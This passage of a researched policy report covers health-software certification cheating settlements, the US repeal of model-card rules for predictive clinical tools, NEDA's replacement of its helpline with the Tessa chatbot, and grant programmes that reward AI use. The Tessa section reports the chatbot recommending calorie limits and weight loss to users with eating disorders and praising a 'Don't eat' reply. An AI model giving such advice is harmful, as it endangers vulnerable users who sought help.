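The government also alleged that the software did not reliably record orders for scans, check for drug interactions in some situations, or keep an accurate log of what users did. It further alleged that the company paid customers kickbacks to recommend the software. The case began with a whistleblower, Brendan Delaney, a technician who had worked on the software for New York City. He received about $30 million. eClinicalWorks denied wrongdoing and said it had settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of litigation. No court ruled on the allegations. The company accepted five years of outside oversight of its software quality and had to offer customers free upgrades or help moving their data to a competitor.

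Doctors could collect HITECH money only for using certified software. Under the legal theory, if the certificate was false, the doctors' claims were also false, even though the doctors did not know it, and the company had caused those false claims.

If the allegation is true, the temptation is easy to understand. Without the certificate, the product was nearly impossible to sell to anyone who wanted the subsidy, while the missing codes would cause problems only for doctors and patients, and only later. Doctors choosing between products had little way to check for missing codes. Because the exact test questions were published, preparing for the test took less work than building the function.

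Drawing the questions at random would have removed most of this advantage. If a program handles 90 per cent of drug codes and a tester picks 16 at random, the chance that it handles all 16 is 0.9 to the power of 16, or about 19 per cent. A program that handles only 16 codes would have almost no chance of passing. ONC could have kept the test items secret and still published the requirement, so that companies knew in advance what their software must do.

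Two similar settlements followed. Greenway Health paid $57.25 million in 2019 over allegations that it altered the version of its software it submitted for testing. NextGen paid $31 million in 2023 over allegations that it passed using an add-on designed only to run the test scripts. Neither case established liability. The three settlements also do not show how common the practice was, because undetected cheating looks the same as an ordinary pass.

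### Labels for predictive tools

HITECH's bonuses have ended, but hospitals and doctors still need certified software to avoid payment cuts under the Medicare programmes that replaced them. Certification therefore gives ONC influence over the record systems that most hospitals and doctors use. Certified products support care at more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based doctors, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. Many of these products now include AI, such as alerts that predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

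Since 2012, ONC had required software to display the source of its clinical advice, such as a citation to a published guideline (Federal Register, 2025). A citation is of little use for a model that has learned its own patterns from patient data, so in December 2023 ONC finalised a rule for predictive tools, known as HTI-1. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines these tools as technology whose algorithms "derive relationships from training or example data". The rule took effect in March 2024, and developers had to comply from January 2025.

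Developers of certified health record software had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, in a list often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a medical AI blog, lists what the card covered: who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The rule set no minimum performance, so a mediocre tool with an accurate card could comply. Developers therefore had less to gain from rigging a test, though hospitals still had to trust what developers wrote.

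Two earlier cases show why a hospital might want those facts. Practice Fusion, a record-system company, admitted in 2020 that it had taken kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer in return for alerts designed to increase opioid prescribing. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a leading maker of hospital record systems, on patients at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Epic disputed the analysis, saying that hospitals need to tune the model to their own patients. To do that, hospitals would need to know how Epic built and tested it.

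### The decision to remove them

In December 2025, less than a year after developers had to comply, ONC proposed abolishing the model cards as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of evidence that the cards were clinically useful and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC finalised the change in October 2026. The final rule removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 proposed, but it still cut the model cards and the risk-management duty. Both requirements end when the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditor, GAO.

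ONC's main practical argument is that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. It also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. The text of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), adds that cheaper certification will bring in new competitors and give hospitals more choice. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the annual saving at $108 million, which the government assumes will continue forever.

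Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. In response to the point about clinicians, some commenters said the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. This seems right, since the person who signs the contract needs to know where a model's training data came from and a doctor on a night shift doesn't. Lawyers writing on Mondaq described the requirements as "some of the only existing federal transparency guardrails for healthcare AI", though narrow ones. The FDA's review of medical devices is only a partial substitute, because it doesn't cover many prediction tools inside record systems.

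The government's case is stronger on evidence of benefit, since nobody seems to have shown that a model card led a hospital to reject or limit a bad tool. But there was less than a year to gather such evidence before ONC proposed to drop the cards, and a decision not to buy a tool leaves little record.

Some developers may keep model cards voluntarily. When ONC proposed dropping a requirement to list patients' implants, it predicted that some developers might keep that function because removing it would be costly and would annoy customers. The argument is weaker for model cards, because a developer has to revise a card each time it retrains the model, and an outdated card can mislead.

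Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts and test the tools themselves, and large ones probably will. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65 per cent of American hospitals said they used predictive models, mostly supplied by the maker of their record system. Of the hospitals using models, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to have run these checks, so poorer hospitals depend most on what the developer chooses to disclose.

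## An eating disorder helpline closed and a chatbot offered instead

In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest American charity devoted to eating disorders, told its helpline staff that it would close the helpline and move to a chatbot called Tessa. Two months later NEDA took Tessa offline because the chatbot had given dieting advice. NEDA had helped to pay for Tessa's development, but the evidence that money for innovation led it to replace people with software is weak.

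### From the union vote to the chatbot's withdrawal

NEDA started the helpline in 1999. People could phone, text or chat online with volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders. A handful of paid staff trained the volunteers and took over in emergencies. The helpline received 69,718 requests for help in 2022, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*.

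Demand had more than doubled from its pre-pandemic level, and the calls had become more serious. Abbie Harper, a staff member, wrote in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that contacts involving suicide, self-harm or child protection had nearly tripled. A 20-year-old volunteer who answered messages from a college room told NPR about a suicidal girl who said she was 11.

In the summer of 2022 the staff asked for more colleagues, ongoing training and chances of promotion. Dissatisfied with NEDA's response, they formed a union. The federal labour board's record of the election, *National Eating Disorders Association* (NLRB, 2023), shows four votes for the union, none against and one void ballot. The board certified the result on 27 March.

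Four days later NEDA's chair, Geoff Craddock, told the staff on a call that they would lose their jobs and that NEDA expected "a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology" around 1 June. NPR obtained a recording of the call and described it in *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, published by WHYY. On the day of the call, NEDA also emailed its volunteers and offered them other roles, including testing Tessa.

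Harper's article in Labor Notes made the plan public on 4 May, and NPR reported it on 24 May. A NEDA spokesperson then told Gizmodo that Tessa was "NOT a replacement for the Helpline" and "can't go off script". Within days Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa recommended losing one or two pounds a week and eating no more than 2,000 calories a day. A diet programme might give anyone the same advice, but trying to lose weight can worsen the illness of someone with an eating disorder.

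According to Maxwell, NEDA first called the account a lie in a social media post, then deleted the post after seeing screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reported that Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar answers from Tessa. On 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

### What the 2018 grant paid for

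Tessa began as an attempt to make an online programme called Student Bodies cheaper. The programme used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy to help young women worry less about their weight and shape. It worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants, but moderators spent more than 45 minutes with them, according to MDedge, a medical news site. Barr Taylor of Palo Alto University, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St Louis and their colleagues therefore wrote a version for a chatbot to deliver. X2AI, a company that later renamed itself Cass, supplied the software.

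NEDA's *Research Grants* lists a 2018 award to Taylor to test whether this chatbot reduced risk factors for eating disorders. That year the charity offered one $100,000 grant and two $50,000 grants for early-career researchers, so Taylor, a senior researcher, probably received the larger one. Two US government health institutes and the Swedish Research Council also supported the trial.

NEDA's *The Feeding Hope Fund for Clinical Research Application Guidelines and Instructions* lists novelty, scientific design and the chance of meaningful results within a year among its selection criteria. NEDA was paying for evidence, which is usually a good use of innovation money. The project aimed to save the labour of a human course moderator, but the grant description does not mention the helpline.

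### What the trial tested

Fitzsimmons-Craft, Taylor and their colleagues published the results in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They recruited 700 women, with an average age of 21, who were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 352 to Tessa and 348 to a waiting list, and followed both groups for six months. Tessa delivered an introduction and eight scripted conversations, at a suggested pace of two a week.

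| Outcome | Tessa compared with waiting list, 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about weight and shape | Lower by 0.20 standard deviations | Lower by 0.19 |
| Belief in thinness as an ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | Lower by 0.29 | No difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of staying free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

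A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small. The average woman in the Tessa group did better than about 58 per cent of the women on the waiting list. The last row is more impressive. If 80 per cent of the women on the waiting list had stayed free of a disorder, odds 2.13 times as high would mean about 90 per cent in the Tessa group. However, the margin of error is wide, from 1.26 to 3.59 at six months.

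The trial's published abstract gives no dropout figure. Women who find a chatbot useless or upsetting are more likely to stop answering questionnaires, which can make the results look better than they are. The people who designed the chatbot also ran the trial, so the evaluation was not fully independent. Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist who sat on NEDA's board and its research council, called the study's structure "very preliminary" and wanted a comparison with another treatment.

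The trial was a respectable test of a cheap prevention course. It could not show whether Tessa could do the work of a helpline, because the women in the comparison group got no immediate help. To test that, researchers would have had to assign people contacting the helpline to either a volunteer or Tessa, then count how many people in each group found treatment and how many emergencies the volunteers and Tessa each missed.

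The users would also have been different. The course was for women aged 18 to 30 who did not yet have an eating disorder, whereas many people contact a helpline because they already have one. The helpline was the human fallback for the people Tessa was not designed to help. During the chatbot's development, researchers excluded women who screened positive for an eating disorder and gave them the details of NEDA's helpline (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*).

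NEDA nevertheless agreed to offer Tessa on its website to people at high risk and to people who screened positive for a disorder. The team hoped to launch it in late February 2022, eight weeks after publishing the trial. Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that it was "the fastest research-to-practice translation I've ever seen".

### How the public version came to differ

The researchers knew that even a scripted chatbot could do harm. Chan and colleagues reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 people who used Tessa between September 2019 and May 2020. When Tessa prompted one user to set a small healthy eating goal, the user replied "Don't eat", and Tessa responded "take a moment to pat yourself on the back". The team replaced the praise with neutral thanks, which no longer rewarded the answer but still did not address it.

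Other faults came from features that X2AI had built for all its chatbots. One user wrote that negative conversations about her body were "only hurting myself", which set off a loop of questions about suicide. The researchers switched off several of these features but kept the crisis feature in case of a real emergency. In the last 26,305 comments they found only minor errors. They recommended regular reviews even after the script was final, because later changes could introduce new faults.

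In 2022 Cass made a much bigger change. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" had added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, which composes new replies instead of choosing from a script. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. The contract would probably settle who is right, but neither side quoted it publicly. The trial had ended before the upgrade, so it could not show that the new version was safe.

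Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, had warned NEDA in October 2022 by sending screenshots in which Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. Rauws said this text was scripted, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson said she did not know which incident Rauws meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA had reason to know before it announced the closure that Tessa could produce unscripted replies.

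*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly scripted, because even the tested version contained some AI. This is correct, but the AI in that version judged whether a user's message was positive or negative and then picked a reply that people had written. The researchers could therefore read every possible reply in advance, which became impossible once the software could write its own. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on AI in eating disorder care, uses the case to show that a chatbot can fail even after a randomised trial has validated it, but the version that failed was not the one the trial had validated.

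### Whether innovation funding caused the closure

No public document shows that a donor, foundation or government agency asked NEDA to close the helpline or replace it with a chatbot. NEDA gave the 2018 grant rather than receiving it, and did so before the pandemic, the surge in calls and the union drive. Without the grant, NEDA might have had no Tessa to promote, but it might still have closed the helpline.

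Better evidence is that NEDA did not reopen the helpline after it withdrew Tessa, so the closure did not depend on having a working chatbot. Tessa may still have made the decision easier to make and announce. In June 2023 Thompson said that NEDA had made "two separate decisions" and had confused people by announcing them together. That is hard to reconcile with Craddock's talk of a transition, though Tessa had been in use alongside the helpline since at least October 2022.

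NEDA said it closed the helpline because it had become too risky and too slow. It told volunteers by email that the law now required it to report cases such as child abuse and risk of suicide, which raised its insurance premiums. Lauren Smolar, a NEDA vice-president, said that volunteers had no crisis training. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46 per cent of first contacts, and some people waited between 6 and 11 days for an answer. The waiting times are a good reason to change the service but not to close it, since the staff had been asking for more colleagues. The liability argument is stronger, because closing the helpline removed the risk to NEDA, though it did nothing for the callers in danger.

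The union said that NEDA was punishing its staff for organising. The timing supports this, and NEDA's public statements did not cite a plan dated before the union drive, which would be the obvious rebuttal. The union filed a charge on 3 April alleging unlawful dismissal and refusal to bargain. The NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) shows that the board approved the charge's withdrawal on 31 May, so it never ruled on the claim. Harper later wrote in Nonprofit Quarterly's *We Organized Our Nonprofit and Lost Our Jobs* that the staff received severance. NEDA denied any connection with the union, though it could have had both motives.

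The charity was also short of money, as the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *National Eating Disorders Association* show.

| Year | Income ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Surplus or deficit ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.8 | 4.3 | +1.5 | 2.7 |
| 2020 | 3.1 | 4.3 | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | 3.2 | 3.6 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 3.1 | 3.3 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
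| 2023 | 5.4 | 3.6 | +1.8 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 1.9 | 2.5 | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Almost all of NEDA's income came from donations, and it earned no fees for its services. When calls doubled, its costs could rise without a matching rise in income. Income fell by almost half in 2020 and stayed low for three years. The negative net assets at the end of 2022 probably make NEDA's finances look worse than they were, because net assets fell by far more than that year's deficit and the fall reversed in 2023. An accounting change may explain much of the fall.

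A shortage of money could therefore have encouraged NEDA to close the helpline, though the figures do not show what the service cost. A shortage is less likely to explain why the helpline stayed closed, since NEDA ended 2023 with a surplus of $1.8 million. Weak funding for the human service is a more plausible financial cause than generous funding for the chatbot, but liability and the dispute with staff probably mattered at least as much as money.

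### The missing safety practices

The most obvious gap was in testing the upgraded Tessa before deployment. Maxwell got bad advice by asking a simple question and a follow-up, and Conason reproduced the problem, so someone who knew eating disorders would probably have found it with just an afternoon of questions. NEDA and Cass also needed a clear agreement that any change to how Tessa produced replies required NEDA's written approval and a new test.

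Monitoring would have taken little time. Chan and colleagues spent no more than 60 hours reading transcripts over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings and the time to make the fixes. Yet it was outsiders who reported the faults of October 2022 and May 2023. Cass quickly removed the snack advice after Ostroff's complaint, but the complaint was also a reason to check the rest of Tessa's replies before promoting the chatbot more widely.

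The public version of Tessa also lacked the trial's limits on who could use it. The trial had admitted only women whom the researchers had screened, while Gizmodo's reporter could open the public version and start typing. Tessa did not respond to "I hate my body", though it did respond to a message about self-harm.

Closing the helpline then removed most of the human support people could fall back on. NEDA's website still directed them to Crisis Text Line, a separate charity whose volunteers answer at any hour. That service covered emergencies, but not the ordinary questions about symptoms and treatment that the helpline existed to answer. One volunteer asked why NEDA could not keep both, with a chatbot to sort enquiries and people to answer them.

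The case for chatbots in this field is reasonable. Only about a fifth of people with eating disorders get treatment, and some are too ashamed to talk to a person at first. Fitzsimmons-Craft, who has since worked on another chat tool, makes this argument in WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* (2025), and adds, "My goal has never been to replace people." In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (2025), Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues tested a scripted chatbot in a more limited role, as support for people already waiting for treatment.

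After the helpline closed, NEDA no longer offered help by phone or online chat, the journalist Elizabeth Meisenzahl reported. NEDA now offers mainly online information, including a screening test, a directory of treatment providers and a list of free and low-cost support. About 110,000 people a year take the test, according to NEDA's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The report also describes webinars, local events and a large cut in staff during 2024.

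## US education and rural health grants that award points for technology

No funder is known to have asked NEDA to adopt its chatbot, but two newer American programmes request technology in writing and award points for it. In April 2026 the federal Education Department adopted a priority that lets it favour grant applications involving AI. The Rural Health Transformation Program, a $50 billion fund that Congress created in 2025, scores states partly on their plans for tools such as health chatbots. Readers can calculate from the published rules how much money depends on including AI, but it is much harder to tell whether the points have changed what anyone does.

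### What counts as an AI project

The U.S. Department of Education uses a *priority* to describe the kind of project it wants to encourage, and it can attach one to any of its competitive grants. Its AI priority, set out in *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), took effect on 13 May. Half of the priority covers teaching people about AI, through school and college courses, teacher training and job certificates. The other half covers using AI, for example to tutor students who have fallen behind, support disabled children, evaluate teachers or cut paperwork. A project qualifies by doing any one of the 22 activities listed.

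One of the 22 is to "build evidence of appropriate methods of integrating AI into education". The Department said this could include pilots and demonstrations. A university could therefore qualify by running a randomised trial of an AI tutor, without promising to introduce it anywhere else. The wording is about how to use AI rather than whether to use it, but a careful trial that found harm would presumably still count.

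The Department decides separately for each competition how much the priority matters:

- Under an *absolute priority*, it considers only applications that meet the priority.
- Under a *competitive preference priority*, it gives qualifying applications extra points, or chooses them over others of comparable merit.
- Under an *invitational priority*, it says that it would like to see such projects but gives them no advantage.

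It can also use only part of the list. The April text therefore does not allocate money by itself, and applicants earn points for building evidence only in a competition that includes that activity.

### The safeguards the Department declined to require

More than 300 people and organisations commented on the draft. Many welcomed it, but others objected that AI tools were unstudied. One argued that the Department had no right to give children technology that nobody had diligently tested. The Department replied, correctly, that it was not directly providing students with AI, but it was offering to pay others to do so.

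Several commenters wanted the Department to fund trials in school districts and create a framework for judging AI tools. Others wanted sellers to disclose how they collect and protect student data and whether they train their models on it. The Department agreed that evidence was important, but said it would consider evidence requirements separately for each grant competition.

Many commenters also wanted schools to get parents' consent before using AI, and some asked for a right to opt out. The Department refused to require either nationally because it thought such questions were "optimally decided at the state and local level". This argument has some force, because a rule that suits a chatbot for six-year-olds may be absurd for a college coding course, and federal privacy law applies anyway. But the Department is then encouraging AI use nationally while leaving most safeguards to states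 and districts. A district that asks every parent for consent does extra work that earns no credit under the list of activities.

One commenter asked for mandatory bias testing, and another wanted grantees to document the data and limitations behind high-stakes decisions such as grading. The Department answered that grantees must already obey civil rights law, that its 2025 guidance covered many of these issues, and that documentation rules would duplicate existing ones. This answer is less convincing, because a school that has never tested its grading software may not know that it is discriminating.

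The Department added training for teachers that takes account of "students' safety factors in AI tool selections", and added accessible design to the list. It also changed "appropriate use" of AI to "appropriate and ethical use", without defining "ethical".

### How five points can decide a grant

Three days after publishing the priority, the government used it in the Supporting Effective Educator Development (SEED) competition, which funds training for teachers and school leaders. The Labor Department ran the competition for the Education Department. About $90 million was available, and 25 to 30 awards were expected. Under the U.S. Department of Education's *Notice Announcing Supporting Effective Educator Development Program Competition* (2026), a company could not apply alone but could join a university or charity. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Effective Educator Development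 (SEED)* (2026) lists the scoring rules.

| What reviewers score | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project design | 40 |
| Management plan | 25 |
| Evaluation | 25 |
| Resources | 10 |
| Extra: endorsement by a governor or state education chief | 10 |
| Extra: AI training for teachers | 5 |
| Extra: apprenticeships | 5 |

Suppose one application scores 84 on the four main criteria and earns all 5 AI points, totalling 89. A rival scores 88 on the main criteria and does not mention AI. If neither gets any other extra points and only one grant is left, the first application would normally win, even though reviewers rated the second project higher. A governor's endorsement would matter more than the AI points, because it would add 10 points and lift the rival to 98.

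Evaluation carries far more points than AI, so an applicant cannot make up for a missing evaluation by adding AI training. But an applicant whose evaluation method is already adequate may gain more points by doing so than by improving the method. Reviewers can give 7 points for a method that could meet the strictest standard of the What Works Clearinghouse, the federal service that rates education research. Improving the method from the bottom of the "adequate" band to "exceptional" earns 3 points and may require a randomised trial, while adding AI training can earn 5 and may require only some workshops.

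Applicants can also see what their rivals are likely to do. If every serious applicant adds AI training, the 5 points don't change the ranking, but anyone who leaves it out starts 5 points behind. The preference then works almost like an entry requirement, and the government pays for AI training in every project without choosing better projects.

SEED is fairly cautious in what it rewards, however. Of the 22 listed activities, it awards AI points only for training teachers to bring the fundamentals of AI into their own subjects. Putting an AI tutor in a classroom earns none. The training can cover AI literacy, which the Education Department defines to include critically evaluating the technology's risks. Teachers who have learned that chatbots invent facts are a useful safeguard, so these 5 points may do more for safety than the priority as a whole. The drawback is that testing an AI tutor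 earns no AI points either.

SEED also requires evidence. Projects for teachers must cite at least one good study with a comparison group that found a significant benefit, while projects for principals can rely on a weaker, correlational study. Applicants need further evidence for the reading or mathematics part of their plans. (The earlier Investing in Innovation Fund went further, giving larger grants to projects with stronger evidence.) But none of these requirements applies to the AI component, so a university with a well-tested reading programme can add an untested AI course and receive the extra points.

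The Education Department also set aside $50 million for AI in a grant competition under the Fund for the Improvement of Postsecondary Education, which supports new approaches at colleges. Setting money aside is a stronger incentive than awarding bonus points, because only colleges with an AI project can compete for that money.

A list of winners would not show whether either incentive changed anyone's plans, because many colleges were already adding AI courses. A better test for SEED would compare the share of all applicants who proposed AI training in 2026 with the share in earlier rounds, which offered no points for it. Even then, growing interest in AI would account for some of any increase.

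### How the rural health fund divides $50 billion

The Rural Health Transformation Program began as a political compromise. The law that created it in July 2025 also cut Medicaid deeply, and senators worried that rural hospitals would suffer. The health policy organisation KFF estimates the cut in rural areas at $137 billion over ten years, so the $50 billion fund could offset a little over a third of it (KFF's *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025)).

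The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) distributes $10 billion a year in rural health grants from 2026 to 2030. Only states could apply, and all 50 received grants. CMS splits half of the money equally, so each state gets $100 million a year from that half. It allocates another quarter by measures of need, such as the size of the rural population, which it calculated once and will not update. The remaining quarter depends mostly on the projects a state proposes and the policies it adopts, and CMS rescores that part every year.

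CMS's official notice, *Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025), lists the weight of each factor CMS uses to divide the $25 billion that it does not share equally. "Consumer-facing tech" carries 3.75 per cent, or about $940 million over five years. The notice describes symptom checkers and AI chatbots as ways to help patients who live far from care or in places short of staff.

| Factor | Weight | Value over five years |
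|---|---|---|
| Consumer-facing technology | 3.75% | $938 million |
| Remote care | 3.75% | $938 million |
| Data infrastructure | 3.75% | $938 million |
| Recruiting health workers | 3.75% | $938 million |
| Emergency medical services | 3.75% | $938 million |
| Letting clinicians licensed in one state work in others | 1.75% | $438 million |
| Letting nurses, pharmacists and others do more without a doctor | 1.75% | $438 million |
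| Barring food-aid recipients from buying items such as soft drinks | 3.75% | $938 million |

The three technology factors make up 11.25 per cent of the formula, and recruitment, emergency services and the two rules on who may practise together make up 11 per cent. As written, the formula therefore doesn't favour technology over people.

States compete for a fixed sum under each scoring factor. CMS's *Rural Health Transformation (RHT) Program Scoring Calculation Fact Sheet* uses the factor for laws that restrict new health facilities as an example. This factor has a weight of 1.75 per cent, so it accounts for $87.5 million of the $5 billion available each year. In the example, a state scores 75 of the 2,500 points earned by all states, so it gets 3 per cent of the $87.5 million, or about $2.6 million.

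Funding for consumer technology is $187.5 million a year, an average of $3.75 million per state. A state that proposes nothing in this category, for instance because it doesn't want to buy chatbots, gets none of this money, and its share goes to the other states. An average state would lose only slightly under 2 per cent of its award this way.

The weights determine how much each state receives, but states have wide freedom over how to spend it, so the $940 million is not a budget for chatbots. One state might earn $4 million for an impressive chatbot plan that costs $1 million to carry out, while another might spend much more on technology than its score earns it.

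### What a cautious state could lose

CMS's reviewers score each proposal on five criteria worth 20 points each. Two criteria favour large plans. Under "strategy", a proposal for "small, incremental changes" gets at most 4 points, while a plan to transform rural care gets at least 15. The highest marks for "projected impact" go to projects that would transform care across the state. A chatbot trial in two clinics would probably score badly on both. It could score well on two others, which reward measurable outcomes backed by published research and a realistic plan for carrying out and overseeing the work. The fifth criterion is whether the project can continue after the federal money ends.

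In the first year, a state could get at most half of the points its proposals might eventually earn. It earns the rest by carrying them out. CMS has not said in the notice exactly how it converts progress into points, but a simple example shows what delay might cost. Suppose all 50 states propose equally good chatbot projects. The following year, 49 finish the work and earn full points, while one is still testing and stays at half. That state would receive about $1.9 million for the year instead of $3.75 million.

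That loss is small enough for a state to accept, but a state that was equally slow with everything would lose more. KFF calculates that about $8 billion over the five years depends on the scores for states' projects, or $32 million a year for an average state. A state that stayed at half points while every other state finished would lose about $16 million a year, or 8 per cent of a typical award.

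States also risk having to pay money back. If a state promised to change a policy and has not done so by the end of 2027, or 2028 in two cases, it loses the points and CMS recovers the money the state received for them. For projects, failing to carry out the approved plan is a violation under the notice. The state then has 90 days to correct it before CMS may withhold money or take it back, and the state cannot appeal to a court. Money that a state has not spent by the end of the following financial year goes back into the fund for CMS to redistribute.

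These rules make sense for a state that promised a service and never delivered it. It is less clear how they apply to a state that tested a chatbot, found it unsafe and dropped it. CMS can approve a change of plan in "rare and extenuating circumstances", such as catastrophes and drastic changes in a state's health system. A bad test result is neither, though CMS does not present its examples as a complete list. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, has said he expects states to learn from failures as well as successes. States could rely on that statement much more if a rule let them replace a failed tool without penalty.

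An analysis of the notice published by the West Virginia Governor's Office (2025) advised that consultation "should be balanced with speed and focus" and warned that yearly rescoring made it more important to get the plan right from the start. This is direct evidence that at least one state read the rules as a reason to hurry, but it does not show that the state skipped a safety test as a result.

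The scoring improves from 2028, when a project's score will also depend on whether it has produced measurable benefits in access to care, patients' health or total cost. A state with a chatbot that nobody uses should lose points. But any one of these benefits is enough, so a tool that saves money could score well without making anyone healthier. States have also had to choose their tools long before this test begins.

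### Payroll and the case for lasting change

Many rural hospitals lack money for ordinary costs, especially staff, and the fund does little to cover these costs directly. A state cannot use it to replace existing funding for salaries. Payments to providers for care may not exceed 15 per cent of a state's award in any year, and they cannot duplicate what insurers already pay. The hospital industry has asked CMS to relax the limits on these payments and on building work. A group of senators warned that small rural providers would struggle to compete with larger organisations for the money.

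CMS argues that temporary money should not pay for permanent costs. A hospital that used a federal grant to meet its payroll would face the same shortfall when the fund ends. CMS wants states to build things that last, such as shared services, better data systems and a larger local workforce. CMS reports in its notice that urban areas have 8.8 times as many specialists per patient as rural areas, a shortage that no grant could fix quickly. Even a limited remote service might be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise see nobody.

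The argument is sound for a new data system or a training course. It is weaker for AI tools that hospitals rent, because a subscription is also an operating cost, which someone must keep paying after 2030. Someone must also keep checking the tool. A rural clinic that installs a symptom checker still needs a nurse to take over when the software gives a poor answer, and the places with the most reason to use the software often have the fewest nurses.

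The rules allow states to pay for new staff. The permitted uses in CMS's *Transforming Rural Healthcare in America* include training hospitals to use AI and recruiting clinicians who agree to work in a rural area for at least five years. A state could combine the two by hiring nurses to supervise a remote monitoring service. But it cannot easily use the fund to keep an existing nurse whose hospital has run out of money, so the fund is better at adding human fallback than at preserving it.

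### What states have promised and spent

States' plans vary, and much of their content is not AI. Alabama is paying for robots that let specialists perform ultrasound scans remotely, and Alaska is paying for drones that deliver medicine. Nevada is spending on recruitment. KFF also reports that some states are promoting AI tools for diagnosis.

CMS's *Rural Tech Catalyst Fund Resource Guide* describes an optional fund through which a state can give companies early money for consumer technology without taking shares in return. The fund is meant for products that "push boundaries" in preventing and managing chronic disease. A state may put in up to $20 million a year or 10 per cent of its award, whichever is less. Early testing probably matters more here than anywhere else in the programme, because the products may have little or no record of use.

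By contrast, CMS lets a state spend no more than 5 per cent of its award on replacing electronic record systems that were already certified under HITECH.

Nobody outside government can yet add up how much states have spent on AI. CMS requires states to report which organisations receive the money and for what purpose, and the first quarterly reports were due on 29 November 2026. CMS will release progress reports on request but does not plan to publish them routinely. The reports include a category for health technology vendors, which would cover ordinary software as well as AI. *Democrats Demand Answers From Oz After Delay in $50B Rural Health Awards* (Tribble, 2026) reported that 18 Democrats in Congress complained in November of an "alarming lack of public transparency".

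The second-year awards are the first sign of how rescoring works in practice. CMS was supposed to settle them by the end of October but told states that it needed more time (Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith, *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America’s Health*, 2026). It announced the full $10 billion on 9 November (*Trump Administration Announces $10 Billion in Second Year of Rural Health Transformation*, 2026). *Trump administration announces $10B in awards* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that the amounts depended partly on how states had carried out their plans so far.

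Awards changed little in the second year. First-year awards ranged from $147 million for New Jersey to $281 million for Texas. McBride (2026), in *Rural Health Transformation Program distributions Year 2*, found that second-year awards ranged from $142 million to $281 million, with the same two states at either end. The amount per rural resident still varied widely, from under $100 in twelve states to over $500 in eight, according to KFF's *Second-Year Rural Health Fund Awards Per Rural Resident Continue to Vary Widely* (2026).

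Small changes in the awards do not prove that the incentive is weak. Three quarters of the money is fixed, and the rest depends on how each state compares with the others. If the threat of losing money made every state hurry equally, their shares would stay the same. The awards also don't show whether a state lost points for delaying an AI tool, because each award combines the scores for all 23 factors.

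All 50 states take part, so funded states can't be compared with unfunded ones. But many state health departments had rural health plans before CMS published its scoring rules in September 2025. If a state's earlier plan didn't include chatbots but its application two months after the rules did, the points probably influenced the decision to add them.

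## Britain's fund for AI in chest diagnosis

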